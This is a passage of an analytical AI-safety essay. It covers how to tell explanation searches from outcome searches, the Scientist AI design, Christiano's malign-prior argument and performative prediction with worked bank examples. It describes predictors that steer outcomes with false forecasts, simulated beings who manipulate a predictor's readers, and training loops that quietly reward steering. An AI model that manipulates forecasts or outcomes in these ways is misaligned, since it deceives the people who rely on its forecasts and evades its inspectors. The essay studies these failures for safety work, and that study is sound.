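Searching for an explanation involves choices too. Suppose the pump's fault-finder needs an hour to simulate each fault and check how well it would explain the log. The program should start with the simulation most likely to change the diagnosis. It makes this choice for its effects, but those effects are all on its own computation. The choice doesn't change the log or the exact posterior, and only helps the program approach that posterior sooner.

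Such choices can still distort the answer. If the program never simulates a seized bearing, it will compare only the blocked filter and the broken gauge. Their products of prior and likelihood were 0.06 and 0.09, so it will report a broken gauge with 60% probability. The full calculation gave the gauge 30% and the bearing 50%, so leaving out one simulation doubled the gauge's probability even though the others were accurate.

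An inspector should therefore ask how the program decides what to simulate. If it chooses simulations by their expected improvement in accuracy on the existing log, the choice does not depend on how the results would affect the world. If it skips simulating the bearing because a bearing diagnosis would lead the crew to shut the pump down for a week, it is choosing calculations by their effect on what people will do, and that choice is an outcome search.

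Requesting an experiment changes the data the program will receive. A common score for experiments is expected information gain, the average amount by which the result would reduce uncertainty. With posteriors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the fault-finder's uncertainty is 1.49 bits. The program could ask the crew to inspect one part, or to override the shutdown and force the motor to full power. Suppose full power would snap the shaft if the bearing had seized, overheat the pump if the filter was blocked, and do no damage if only the gauge was broken.

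| Test | Expected information gain | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the filter | 0.72 bits | None |
| Inspect the gauge | 0.88 bits | None |
| Inspect the bearing | 1.00 bit | None |
| Force the motor | 1.49 bits | Likely |

Forcing the motor scores highest because it would distinguish all three faults. A program that chose tests by this score would be running an outcome search, since the score depends on how a request would lead, through the crew and the pump, to the next reading. The program would probably wreck the pump, even though its only goal is to diagnose the fault. Engineers could make the search safer by subtracting a penalty for damage from the score, but it would still be an outcome search.

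Looking up an old maintenance record is a milder case. The query doesn't affect the pump, but the program can gain from it only if something outside responds, so strictly by the criterion, this is a path through the world. How much that matters depends on what else the query can do. Reading a static archive is unlikely to change anything important, but querying a live control panel might.

### The Explainer and the Predictor

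In the Scientist AI, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that may bear on a question, and the Predictor evaluates them. The Predictor can also answer directly, which Bengio and colleagues compare to fast, intuitive thinking. Answering with the Explainer's help is slower but should make the answers more coherent.

Suppose someone asks whether the pump will run once the crew has replaced the filter. A hasty direct answer might be 0.6, because 60% of stalls come from blocked filters. The Explainer proposes the statement "the bearing has seized", and the Predictor gives it a probability of 0.5. If the bearing has seized, a new filter won't help. If it hasn't, the remaining possibilities are the filter and the gauge, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, so the new filter will work 40% of the time. The combined answer is

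0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

When listing every relevant possibility would take too long, the system samples several sets of statements and averages the results. The Explainer is an amortized sampler, so it may do much of its searching during training.

Fornasiere and colleagues think that the component that generates ideas doesn't have to meet the same safety standard as the one that judges them. Even if the generator produces misleading or self-serving arguments, a neutral judge can reject them. They compare this to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier uses advice from a powerful, untrusted prover.

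The comparison seems stronger for false statements than for missing ones. The Predictor can give a false statement a low probability, but if the Explainer omits the bearing, the Predictor may have nothing to reject. Bengio and colleagues' design offers some protection against such omissions. If the question involves a record of someone making a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its proposals. An operator's note that "the bearing has gone" would therefore put the bearing on the list, but this rule doesn't guarantee that the Explainer will include a possibility nobody has written down.

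Neither component is meant to seek new evidence. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine two theories that fit all past observations equally well. A human scientist might design an experiment to decide between them, but the Scientist AI would average over both. They claim that it has "no drive to resolve uncertainty through intervention in the world", and that users have no way to give it one. The claim follows from the intended training target, the posterior on a fixed dataset, and not from study of a finished network, because LawZero was still building the system when they wrote in March 2026.

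This restraint is a limitation, because past data often aren't enough to determine what causes what. If a pump's motor runs hot whenever the flow is low, the heat may be reducing the flow or the low flow may be heating the motor. Someone may have to change one and watch the other. Bengio and colleagues leave decisions about such experiments to people or to the scaffold, which can gather information under explicit rules that people can audit. They allow tool use only if it makes the answer to the current question more accurate and doesn't train the Predictor to steer the world through its requests. Choosing experiments therefore still involves an outcome search, but the design moves that search to where people can read its score.

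### The malign prior argument

A hypothesis can describe a planner. For example, the fault-finder might consider the hypothesis that a bearing salesman has been forging the pump's log. To predict the next entry under this hypothesis, the program has to work out what the salesman would write to sell a bearing. If the program selects this hypothesis, it will predict whatever entry serves the salesman. That is appropriate if he exists, but he could also influence the prediction if he existed only in a hypothesis that happened to fit the data well.

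In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that something similar could happen to an ideal predictor. The predictor uses the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, which treats every computer program that could have produced the data as a hypothesis. A program L bits long has a weight proportional to 2^−L, so each additional bit halves the weight. To predict the next bit, the predictor takes the programs that have printed the data correctly so far and compares the total weight of those that print 1 next with that of those that print 0.

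No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, but it would be an explanation search, with simplicity as the measure of prior plausibility. Christiano's claim is that the prior may nevertheless be "malign". Mark Xu sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020):

1. Very short programs can simulate whole universes. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a few rules. Xu estimates that 16 bytes might be enough for the rules, a suitable starting pattern and an instruction to print the state of a certain cell at regular intervals. He gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range for a universe with intelligent life.
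2. If such a universe runs for long enough, beings with preferences may evolve in it and gain control over much of it.
3. These beings may realise that their universe is a short program. Whatever they write in an easily specified cell would then influence anyone who makes predictions with the universal prior.
4. They simulate other universes, look for people who are using the prior to make important decisions, and write out the data that those people are seeing. The program that contains the beings therefore keeps predicting correctly and keeps its weight.
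5. When an important decision arrives, they write the prediction that will lead to the choice they prefer.

An honest program may be longer than the beings' program, even though it doesn't have to simulate another universe. If the data come from a camera, for example, the honest program must simulate our universe and also specify where the camera is, which may take many bits. The beings can choose their targets after studying the possibilities, without making their program any longer.

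The beings can also ignore most targets. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so different versions of the universal prior favour different universes. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion would use a version that favours the beings' own, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand would be important enough to interest them. By concentrating on these cases, they could put a billion to a trillion times as much predictive weight on each, which is equivalent to shortening the program by about 30 to 40 bits. If these guesses are roughly right, the gain could offset the extra length of a program that predicts by simulating the beings.

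### Replies to the argument

Xu responds to the objection that a program that predicts well and then turns malign must be longer than one that simply predicts well. According to Xu, the program contains the laws of a universe, and the beings who evolve there think of the strategy themselves, so the program contains no instruction to turn malign.

Another reply is that the beings can't see which cell the program prints, because printing has no effect inside their universe. They could write to several of the likeliest cells at once, but the simplest cells to specify may be ones they can't control. Xu responds that an honest program also needs a complicated rule for picking out its data, so the beings' cell only has to be simple to specify by comparison.

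The beings would also need enormous computing power to find out how others use the prior. In the discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a 2024 post by the blogger nostalgebraist, one objection is that the argument depends on a gap between the power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. A commenter replies that such gaps are common because algorithms for the same problem differ greatly in efficiency. This reply makes a gap plausible in general, but doesn't show that the beings could exploit one here.

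Perhaps the strongest reply is that steering reduces the weight of the beings' program. Suppose that program starts with 2⁴⁰ times the weight of an honest one. Each time the beings give a probability of 1% to something that then happens, and the honest program gives it 99%, their advantage shrinks by a factor of 99. After seven such errors, the honest program has the greater weight. More generally, the universal predictor's total loss, in bits, exceeds that of an honest program by at most the honest program's length.

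This limits how often the beings can mislead a predictor, but one false prediction at the right moment might be enough for them. The limit also assumes that the data don't depend on the predictor's output. If people make a steered prediction true by acting on it, the beings lose no weight.

It is unclear how much of this applies to predictors that someone could build. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that two standard defences of the universal prior are in tension: that its different versions converge with enough data, and that computers can approximate it. This is a reason not to assume that practical approximations share the properties of the ideal. But David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the problem doesn't depend on the universal prior, because a more general argument can replace the original.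 Cole Wyeth writes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) that he came to take the problem more seriously because the universal prior doesn't build in the assumption that a computer inside the world is doing the predicting. He regards this as a mistake that might leave room for an attack, though he still has many reservations.

### How a steered answer passes the criterion

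The universal predictor passes the causal criterion because it weights each program only by its length and by data that have already arrived, not by what the program's prediction will do once someone reads it. But the highest-weighted program may contain an outcome search, in which simulated beings choose a message for its effect on the reader. The predictor would then output that message as its own forecast.

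The simulated chess player's moves score well if they win the game, regardless of what the forecaster tells its audience, whereas the beings' messages score well only if the forecast changes what its readers do. Because both inner searches produce a forecast, the inspector needs to know both how the network uses the top-scoring candidate and whether the inner score counts the effects of that use.

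Bengio and colleagues argue that the Scientist AI's posterior might contain models of malicious agents without itself being an agent. If an explanation involving such an agent came to dominate, they expect that questioning the system about its explanations would reveal it. They add that a posterior that gave substantial weight to a malicious agent would also give a high probability to the harm the agent might do, so the system would become more likely to withhold its answers.

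That reply works well for a saboteur who might damage the pump, because the hypothesis predicts the damage. It seems weaker for the forger. If he wants the crew to feel safe, the hypothesis that he controls the log predicts reassuring entries, and a system that accepted it would forecast little harm. Questioning the system could still expose him if its explanations mention him.

The disagreement is about which hypotheses the prior favours. Bengio and colleagues use a prior that gives more weight to shorter descriptions, and they expect mechanisms capable of sustained, difficult harm to receive little of that weight, because most mechanisms lack the necessary coordination. Christiano argues that a short description need not contain this coordination, since a universe with simple laws could produce it over time. Consequence invariance doesn't settle the disagreement, because the posterior is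 invariant whatever hypotheses it contains. A real network has too little computing power to simulate a universe in enough detail for the beings to evolve, but it could still represent the idea that someone is producing its data for a purpose.

### Labels for searches

A network at the waterworks could easily contain several kinds of search. It might infer the fault from the log, simulate the operator to predict which valve she will open, and choose a test for the crew to run.

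| Search | What its score rewards | What becomes of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the fault | Prior plausibility and fit to the log | A printed diagnosis |
| Simulating the operator | The flow she would get from each valve | A forecast of her choice |
| Choosing a test | Information from the crew's results | A request to the crew |

An inspector should classify each search in the network by its score and by how its result is used. The fault-finder runs an explanation search, and its result serves as a belief. The simulated operator runs an outcome search, but its result also serves as a belief. The test-chooser runs an outcome search and acts on the result. Calling the whole network an agent would misdescribe the diagnosis, and calling it a predictor would hide the test-chooser, which might request a destructive test.

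These classifications can change when the surroundings change. At present, the operator picks a valve without seeing the network's forecast. If she starts reading the forecast first, her choice may come to depend on it.

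## Self-fulfilling predictions

Once the waterworks operator reads the network's forecast before choosing a valve, the forecast helps cause the outcome it predicts. A prediction is performative if releasing it changes the chance of the predicted outcome. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two everyday examples. When a video service predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service that reports a clear road sends drivers there, and the road becomes busier.

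The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this effect made economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics alone. Research on how to reward forecasters relies on *proper* scoring rules, such as the Brier penalty, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her real probability. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most of this research assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. If that assumption fails, a proper scoring rule can reward a false forecast.

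### A bank and its forecast

Suppose a newspaper publishes a chance q that a certain bank will fail this year. Some depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money, so the true chance of failure becomes

0.2 + 0.5q

A forecast of 0 leaves the bank with a 20% chance of failing, and a forecast of 1 raises the chance to 70%. Only a forecast of 0.4, the fixed point, is still correct after it affects the bank's chance of failing, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

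In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a fixed point must exist if the true chance changes continuously with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the argument with a drawing of a square. The forecast runs along the bottom and the true chance up the side, so correct forecasts lie on the diagonal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that stays inside the square must touch the diagonal.

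But a forecaster who wants the lowest expected Brier penalty won't publish the fixed point. If the true chance is p, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Putting 0.2 + 0.5q in place of p reduces this to

0.2 + 0.1q

| Forecast | True chance | Error | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

The best-scoring forecast is 0, which is false. The expected penalty is the squared error plus p(1 − p), which measures how unpredictable the event is. Publishing 0 instead of 0.4 adds 0.04 to the first term, but it makes the bank's fate more predictable, which takes 0.08 off the second. Emily's bribe in the summerhouse case works the same way, except that in the bank case a single prediction is enough.

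This forecaster makes the bank safer only because of the numbers in this example. If the true chance of failure were 0.3 + 0.5q, the correct forecast would be 0.6 and the expected penalty would be 0.3 − 0.1q. The best-scoring forecast would be 1, and publishing it instead of 0.6 would raise the chance of failure from 60% to 80%.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020) and named the two kinds of solution. A model is *performatively stable* if, on the data its release produces, no other model would have a lower loss. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data its own release would produce. In the bank example, 0.4 is stable and 0 is optimal.

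One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version, the chance of heads is 0.6 plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. The stable forecast is 0.625, which matches the resulting chance of heads. The optimal forecast is about 0.667, although the chance of heads is then only 0.633.

Such differences are typical. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues consider cases where the effect of forecasts on outcomes varies smoothly and is drawn from a reasonably spread-out random distribution. They prove that the best-scoring forecast in these cases is almost never a fixed point, except possibly where it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

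Repeated retraining can lead to the stable forecast. Suppose the newspaper starts with 0, finds that 20% of such banks fail, and publishes 0.2 the next year. It then finds that 30% fail and publishes 0.3, then 0.35, then 0.375. The distance from 0.4 halves each time. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if the loss function is suitably well behaved and the model's effect on the data is weak enough. If forecasts had a strong effect in the opposite direction, so that the true chance was 1 − q, a newspaper that started with 0.2 would alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 and never reach the correct forecast of 0.5.

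A stable model has a misleadingly good record. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber, because the data never contradict it. A newspaper that publishes a 0.4 chance of failure will see 40% of such banks fail, but it can't learn from its records that a different forecast would have led to fewer failures. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study a related danger, where a model affects both the people it learns from and the wider population. In the worst case, its predictions misleadingly come true in the sample but are negated in the population. They find a fundamental trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

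### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that there are two ways to be good at performative prediction. A model can fit the world as it currently is, which they call learning, or it can move the world to where prediction is easier, which they call steering. They split the loss from releasing a new model accordingly:

loss after release = loss in the current world + change in loss caused by the release

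Suppose the newspaper has been publishing a forecast of 0.4 and considers publishing 0 instead. If the bank's chance of failing stayed at 40%, a forecast of 0 would have an expected penalty of 0.40, which is 0.16 worse than the present forecast. But publishing 0 lowers the chance of failure to 20%, which reduces the penalty by 0.20. The improvement from steering is larger than the loss from learning, so the total expected penalty falls from 0.24 to 0.20.

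The gradient, the slope that training follows downhill, divides in the same way. For a forecast q, the parts are

learning: q − 0.4

steering: 0.5 − q

The parts of the gradient add up to 0.1 whatever the forecast is, so training that follows the whole gradient lowers the forecast until it reaches 0. Training that follows only the learning part stops at 0.4, where that part is zero.

Ordinary supervised learning follows only the learning part, because the outcomes are already in the dataset and a new forecast can't change them. *Performative Power* (2022) similarly distinguishes firms that use supervised learning on historical data from firms that directly optimize the loss after release. The steering part appears if, for example, developers train the model in a simulation of the depositors and let it adjust its forecasts based on their reactions.

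Internal searches can also differ in whether they steer. Suppose a network compares several forecasts for the bank. If it estimates the chance of failure once and scores every forecast against that estimate, its search only learns. If it makes a separate estimate for each forecast, based on how depositors would react to it, and scores the forecast against that, the search also steers. Both searches use the Brier penalty, so an inspector who identified it would still have to find out whether the estimated chance of failure changes with the forecast.

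### Two correct forecasts

The bank has only one fixed point, so only one forecast is honest. Suppose the depositors of a second bank stay calm if the published chance of failure is below 50% and rush to withdraw their money otherwise. This second bank has a 5% chance of failing if they stay calm and a 95% chance if they rush.

Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.95 are then both correct once published. They also have the same expected penalty, 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and no other forecast has a lower one, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. But the newspaper has to publish a forecast, and whatever determines its choice, such as a coin toss, a rounding error or the order in which a program lists its candidates, also largely determines whether the bank survives.

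The causal criterion isn't useful here. Read strictly, it counts a search for a self-consistent forecast as an outcome search, because a forecast of 0.95 is accurate only if publishing it causes a run on the bank. Yet this search favors neither survival nor failure. A network that selects for failure could publish 0.95 and keep a perfect record for honesty, and a network that favors neither outcome could publish the same number by chance. The criterion can't distinguish these networks by how they score accuracy, because they differ in how they choose between equally accurate forecasts.

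Even a preference for accuracy can lead an AI to favor disaster when its forecasts affect the outcome in more complicated ways. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the chance of a bank run depends on an AI's forecast through a smooth curve with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 have equal Brier penalties of 0.09. The forecast with the lowest penalty is 1, which is not a fixed point. It makes the true chance 0.946 and has a penalty of 0.054. An AI that minimized this penalty would forecast a run with certainty and very probably cause one.

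### Leaving the effects out

One remedy is to have the predictor forecast a world it can't influence. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a *counterfactual oracle* that does this. A random event occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and the designers score the oracle only on those occasions. Nobody has read the answer in those cases, so it can't have affected the outcome. The oracle therefore does best by forecasting what would happen if its answer stayed hidden.

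Suppose the newspaper's first bank would have a 0.3 chance of failing without a forecast. A counterfactual oracle would report 0.3, but publishing this would raise the chance to 0.35, so the forecast would be slightly too low. A strong self-defeating effect would make the error much larger. The method also wastes data, because if the random event hides one answer in a hundred, the designers can't score the other 99.

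Another remedy keeps the published forecast but blocks the steering part of training. A stop-gradient makes the training procedure treat a quantity as a constant. Applying one to the true chance of failure removes the 0.5 − q from the bank's gradient, and the forecast settles at 0.4. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse several procedures based on the same idea. Each holds the outcome's probability fixed while it improves the forecast, then publishes the new forecast and repeats. Under suitable conditions, the forecasts approach a fixed point.

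When there are several fixed points, the starting point can determine which one the procedure reaches. On the bank-run curve, a newspaper that started from 0.55 and repeatedly corrected its forecast would end at 0.1, whereas one that started from 0.65 would end at 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues consider such a procedure potentially safer because it doesn't choose its fixed point to serve any goal. This is an advantage over a forecaster that seeks out disasters, but whether the bank survives still depends on where the forecast happened to start.

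A prediction market can have a similar effect. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the market's forecast comes close to a fixed point if each trader has little influence on it. A small trader can't profit by moving the market towards a more predictable outcome, but can profit by correcting errors in the forecast.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a more selective use of stop-gradients for the Scientist AI. One part of the training objective would fit explanations of past data, and another would fit forecasts based on those explanations. A stop-gradient between them would prevent errors in the forecasts from changing the explanations. They haven't yet analysed whether this satisfies their formal definition of consequence invariance.

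### Changing the score

A different approach is to look for a scoring rule that rewards honesty even when forecasts have effects. Oesterheld and colleagues first calculate how bad the problem can be under the usual rule. With two possible outcomes and the Brier penalty, the error in the best-scoring forecast is at most

strength of effect × distance of the forecast from 0.5

The first bank's strength of effect is 0.5, because each extra point in the forecast adds half a point to the true chance. For a forecast of 0, the limit is therefore 0.25, and the actual error is 0.2. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated effects, the average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

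For two outcomes, special scoring rules can make the maximum error as small as the designers like, provided they know a limit on the strength of the effect. But these rules penalize errors very unevenly. To keep the error below 0.01 (by the same distance measure) with an effect of 0.5, the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct penalizes small mistakes near a probability of 2/3 about 360 times as heavily as equal mistakes near 1/2. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar defect, so an AI trained with one might learn to predict some probabilities well and others badly. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the maximum error arbitrarily small.

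These rules don't solve the problem of two correct forecasts either. They lead the forecaster to either the highest or the lowest fixed point. The rule in the last example favours the highest available probability of whichever outcome the designers list first. For the bank with two fixed points, the best forecast would be 0.95 if "fails" were listed first and 0.05 if "survives" were, so the order of the labels would determine whether depositors ran.

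In an earlier paper, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model with audits. Oesterheld and colleagues say this work covers only two-outcome predictions and particular forms of influence.

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) scores several forecasters against each other in a setting where a decision-maker asks what would happen under each available action and then chooses one. Suppose a regulator can arrange a merger for a bank or leave it alone, and the chance of failure is 0.3 with the merger and 0.95 without it. An honest expert would lead the regulator to choose the merger and would expect a Brier penalty of 0.21. If the expert claimed that the merger would make failure certain, the regulator would probably leave the bank alone. The expert's forecast of 0.95 for that choice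 would then have an expected penalty of only 0.0475, and nobody would test the lie about the merger.

Hudson solves this by making the scoring zero-sum, so that one expert's gain is another's loss. If a rival also forecasts 0.95 for leaving the bank alone, pushing the regulator towards that choice improves both experts' scores equally, so the liar gains nothing. Hudson proves that under this scheme the regulator can identify and take the action they prefer. In a toy environment, training on a zero-sum objective improved accuracy and could remove manipulative behaviour that agents had already learned.

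The idea also works for the newspaper's first bank. Suppose two forecasters submit probabilities a and b, the newspaper publishes the average, and each tries to have a lower penalty than the other. The first forecaster's penalty minus the second's is then

(0.5a² − 0.4a) − (0.5b² − 0.4b)

Whatever b is, the first forecaster does best to submit 0.4, and the same holds for the second. Competition therefore restores the honest forecast.

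But joint scoring can make matters worse for the bank with two fixed points. If both forecasters submit 0.95, the depositors rush to withdraw, and both forecasters are right. If one of them switches to 0.02, the average falls to 0.485, the depositors stay calm, and the chance of failure drops to 5%. The switcher's penalty is then about 0.05 and the rival's is 0.86. Each forecaster can therefore win by changing the bank's chance of failure so that the other's forecast is wrong. Hudson's setting avoids this because the experts forecast the result of each action separately, and their reports affect the outcome only through the regulator's choice. Using joint scores elsewhere would require forecasters that don't collude and a check that the published numbers have no other effect on the outcome.

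### Asking what each forecast would do

The Scientist AI separates the prediction of a forecast's effects from the decision to release it. During training, as Fornasiere and colleagues explain, the designers would ask only what the probability of an event would be if the system were to give a certain answer, while acknowledging that it might give a different one. For the newspaper's first bank, the Predictor would answer as follows:

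| Hypothetical forecast | Predicted chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 |

Each of these questions has one correct answer, and the Predictor doesn't have to decide which forecast to publish. The scaffold decides, by looking for a forecast that meets what Bengio and colleagues call the performative prediction consistency constraint:

q = Q(y | x, do(released answer = q))

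Here Q is the Predictor's probability for the event y, given the context x and the release of q. Only 0.4 satisfies the constraint in the table.

If no forecast satisfies it, the scaffold can choose the one that comes closest. For example, suppose a bank has a 70% chance of failing, but the government would rescue it if the published chance was 50% or more, which would lower the true chance to 10%. Every forecast would then be wrong. The scaffold would publish a forecast just under 50%, because its error of about 20 percentage points is the smallest possible. It would still be false, and publishing it would leave the bank without the rescue.

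If several forecasts satisfy the constraint, the scaffold needs an explicit rule for selecting one, and people must be able to audit that rule. Bengio and colleagues suggest, for example, preferring the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm. For the bank with two fixed points, this rule would probably select 0.05 and keep the bank open. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a neutral alternative, choosing the forecast that "commits the least about the future". If this means the most uncertain forecast, it doesn't help here, because 0.05 and 0.95 are equally uncertain. Consequence invariance doesn't help either, because if the prior treated the two forecasts alike, so would consequence invariance.

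Choosing the less harmful forecast is still an outcome search, but people can read the rule behind it, as they can with the choice of experiments. They may well dispute that rule. For example, if the bank is insolvent and will lose more money the longer it stays open, a reassuring forecast could do more harm than a run.

The approach also depends on accurate answers to hypothetical questions about the system itself. Bengio and colleagues propose creating small, artificial opportunities for performative prediction and adding the results to the training data. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that ensuring that such answers are accurate is an open problem. If the Predictor underestimated how strongly depositors react, the scaffold would find a fixed point of the wrong curve.

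### The cost in accuracy

People want forecasts in order to act on them, so one objection to training a predictor to disregard its own effects is that it will be less accurate and so fail at its purpose. This is true of a counterfactual oracle, which describes a world where nobody has heard its answer. The objection is less convincing against the do-queries, which are direct questions about the effects of an answer. Training simply doesn't reward the predictor for having those effects.

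Because of that omission, the honest forecast for the first bank has an expected penalty of 0.24, when steering could have achieved 0.20. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable solutions can be far from optimal in this sense, and they develop methods for optimizing the loss after release directly. But *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the optimal model isn't necessarily the best one for the data it produces. In the bank example, the forecast with the better score is 0, for an event that then has a 20% chance of happening. A depositor who wanted to know whether her money was safe would be better served by 0.4, which is accurate when she reads it.

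Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile therefore depends on why someone wants a low penalty. A firm that profits from predictable customers may want to steer them, while a user who wants information loses nothing without steering. Konek and Levinstein accept a similar sacrifice for human believers. In a passage that Marxen quotes, they concede that their view sometimes requires people "to leave accuracy on the table".

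### Hidden incentives in training

Removing steering from each step of training may not remove it from the whole procedure. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when training would encourage a learning system to cause changes in its own future data, even though its designers had tried to make it optimize only for immediate results.

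Their main test resembles a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its future self. At each step, the agent can cooperate or defect. Defecting always increases its immediate reward but lowers the reward available at the next step. An agent that maximizes only its immediate reward should defect every time, so cooperation is a sign that training has rewarded the agent for influencing its own future.

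Krueger and colleagues found that agents could learn to cooperate after adding population-based training, which trains several copies of a system at once and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Each copy learned only from immediate rewards, but the outer loop chose which copies to keep based on their performance over many steps, so it favoured those whose earlier actions had improved their later rewards.

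Suppose each year's forecast affects the bank's chance of failure in the following year. If a model's forecasts are optimized only for accuracy in the current year, they will gradually approach 0.4, and its average penalty will approach 0.24. Another copy has a fault that makes it publish 0 every year. Its average penalty is 0.20, because its false forecasts keep the chance of failure at 20%. An outer loop that keeps the copy with the better long-run record will therefore keep the faulty one, even though no individual training step has rewarded steering.

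Krueger and colleagues also simulated a recommendation system and found that population-based training could make the system change its users more. As a remedy, they proposed *context swapping*, which moves learners between environments so that they don't inherit the effects of their own earlier actions. In the bank example, each model would move to a different bank every year. The faulty copy's false forecasts would then count against it, while other models benefited from the safer banks it left behind.

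These experiments used small simulated environments, so they don't show how often the problem arises in large networks. But they support the Scientist AI's ban on choosing between saved versions of the Predictor based on their errors after deployment. That choice could restore the incentive that the rest of the training procedure had removed, even though a developer might regard it as routine quality control.

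### Predictors that read their own output

A language model can make its predictions come true when it generates text. Software chooses each word according to the model's prediction and adds it to the document, and the model then predicts the next word partly from its own earlier output. In ordinary pretraining, by contrast, the model predicts the next word of texts that already exist, so its predictions can't change them.

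This loop would create an incentive to steer if developers scored the model on how well it predicted its own text. Developers usually train language models with a logarithmic penalty, which is about 0.01 when the model gave the correct word a probability of 0.99, and 1.2 when it gave it 0.3. A model that could choose its own text could therefore keep its penalty low by writing something predictable, such as a nursery rhyme or one word repeated forever. Ordinary pretraining doesn't create this incentive, because the model's predictions don't change the text it has to predict.

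A slower feedback loop runs through the training data. People write about how AI systems behave, and developers train new models on that writing, which may then behave as described. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models' answers more misaligned, while adding documents about aligned AI reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

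The researchers varied the text themselves, so this is evidence that descriptions of AI can help make themselves true. It isn't evidence of an outcome search, because a model that learned from its training data how AI assistants usually talk, and then predicted an assistant's words, would show the same effect without scoring any answer by its consequences.

Human intentions may involve a similar loop. The philosopher J. David Velleman argued in *Practical Reflection* (1989) that an intention is a kind of self-fulfilling belief about what one is going to do. People want to understand their own behaviour, so someone who expects to go for a walk has a motive to go, because she would find it puzzling if she stayed at home. Her belief that she will go therefore helps to bring about the walk. If she would go or stay depending on which she expected, either belief would be true once she held it.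 She can't choose between them on the evidence, so she is free to adopt the one she prefers.

FixDT, a decision theory proposed by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, turns this into a general rule. An agent's beliefs must be a fixed point, meaning they remain correct once the agent holds them. If there are several fixed points, the agent chooses the one with the best expected results. For the bank with two fixed points, the accuracy requirement would leave 0.05 and 0.95, and the agent would choose between them according to its preferences. The Scientist AI's scaffold follows the same two steps, but its designers must write down the preference used in the second.

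## How an intervention could tell the two searches apart

Researchers who study animal learning faced a similar problem decades ago. A rat may press a lever because it wants food and knows that pressing delivers it, or it may press out of habit, regardless of what it now wants. Watching the rat press doesn't show why it does so, so experimenters change one part of its situation and see whether the pressing changes too. An inspector could do the same with a network.

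### Wanting the food and knowing how to get it

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued in 1990 that an animal's action calls for an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires only if there is a certain kind of experimental evidence for one. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), they restated the requirement, saying that the action must come from a desire and an "instrumental" belief interacting rationally. *Actions and Habits* (2018) divides this into two criteria. The desire criterion is that the animal wants the outcome, and the belief criterion is that it believes the action causes the outcome.

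Outcome devaluation tests the desire criterion. In an experiment that Christopher Adams and Dickinson published in 1981, rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind free. The experimenters then paired one of the foods with a drug that causes nausea, so the rats came to dislike it. When the rats could press the lever again, those that disliked the earned food pressed less than those that disliked the free food. Both groups had felt ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference.

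No food arrived during the final test, so a rat could not learn then that pressing produced something nasty. It had to combine two things it had learned separately: pressing produces this food, and this food is bad. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a gentler version, in which a rat presses a lever for pellets and pulls a chain for sugar solution, and the experimenters let it have its fill of one.

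Contingency degradation tests the belief criterion. It leaves the food as attractive as before and weakens the link between action and food. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the standard measure of that link:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

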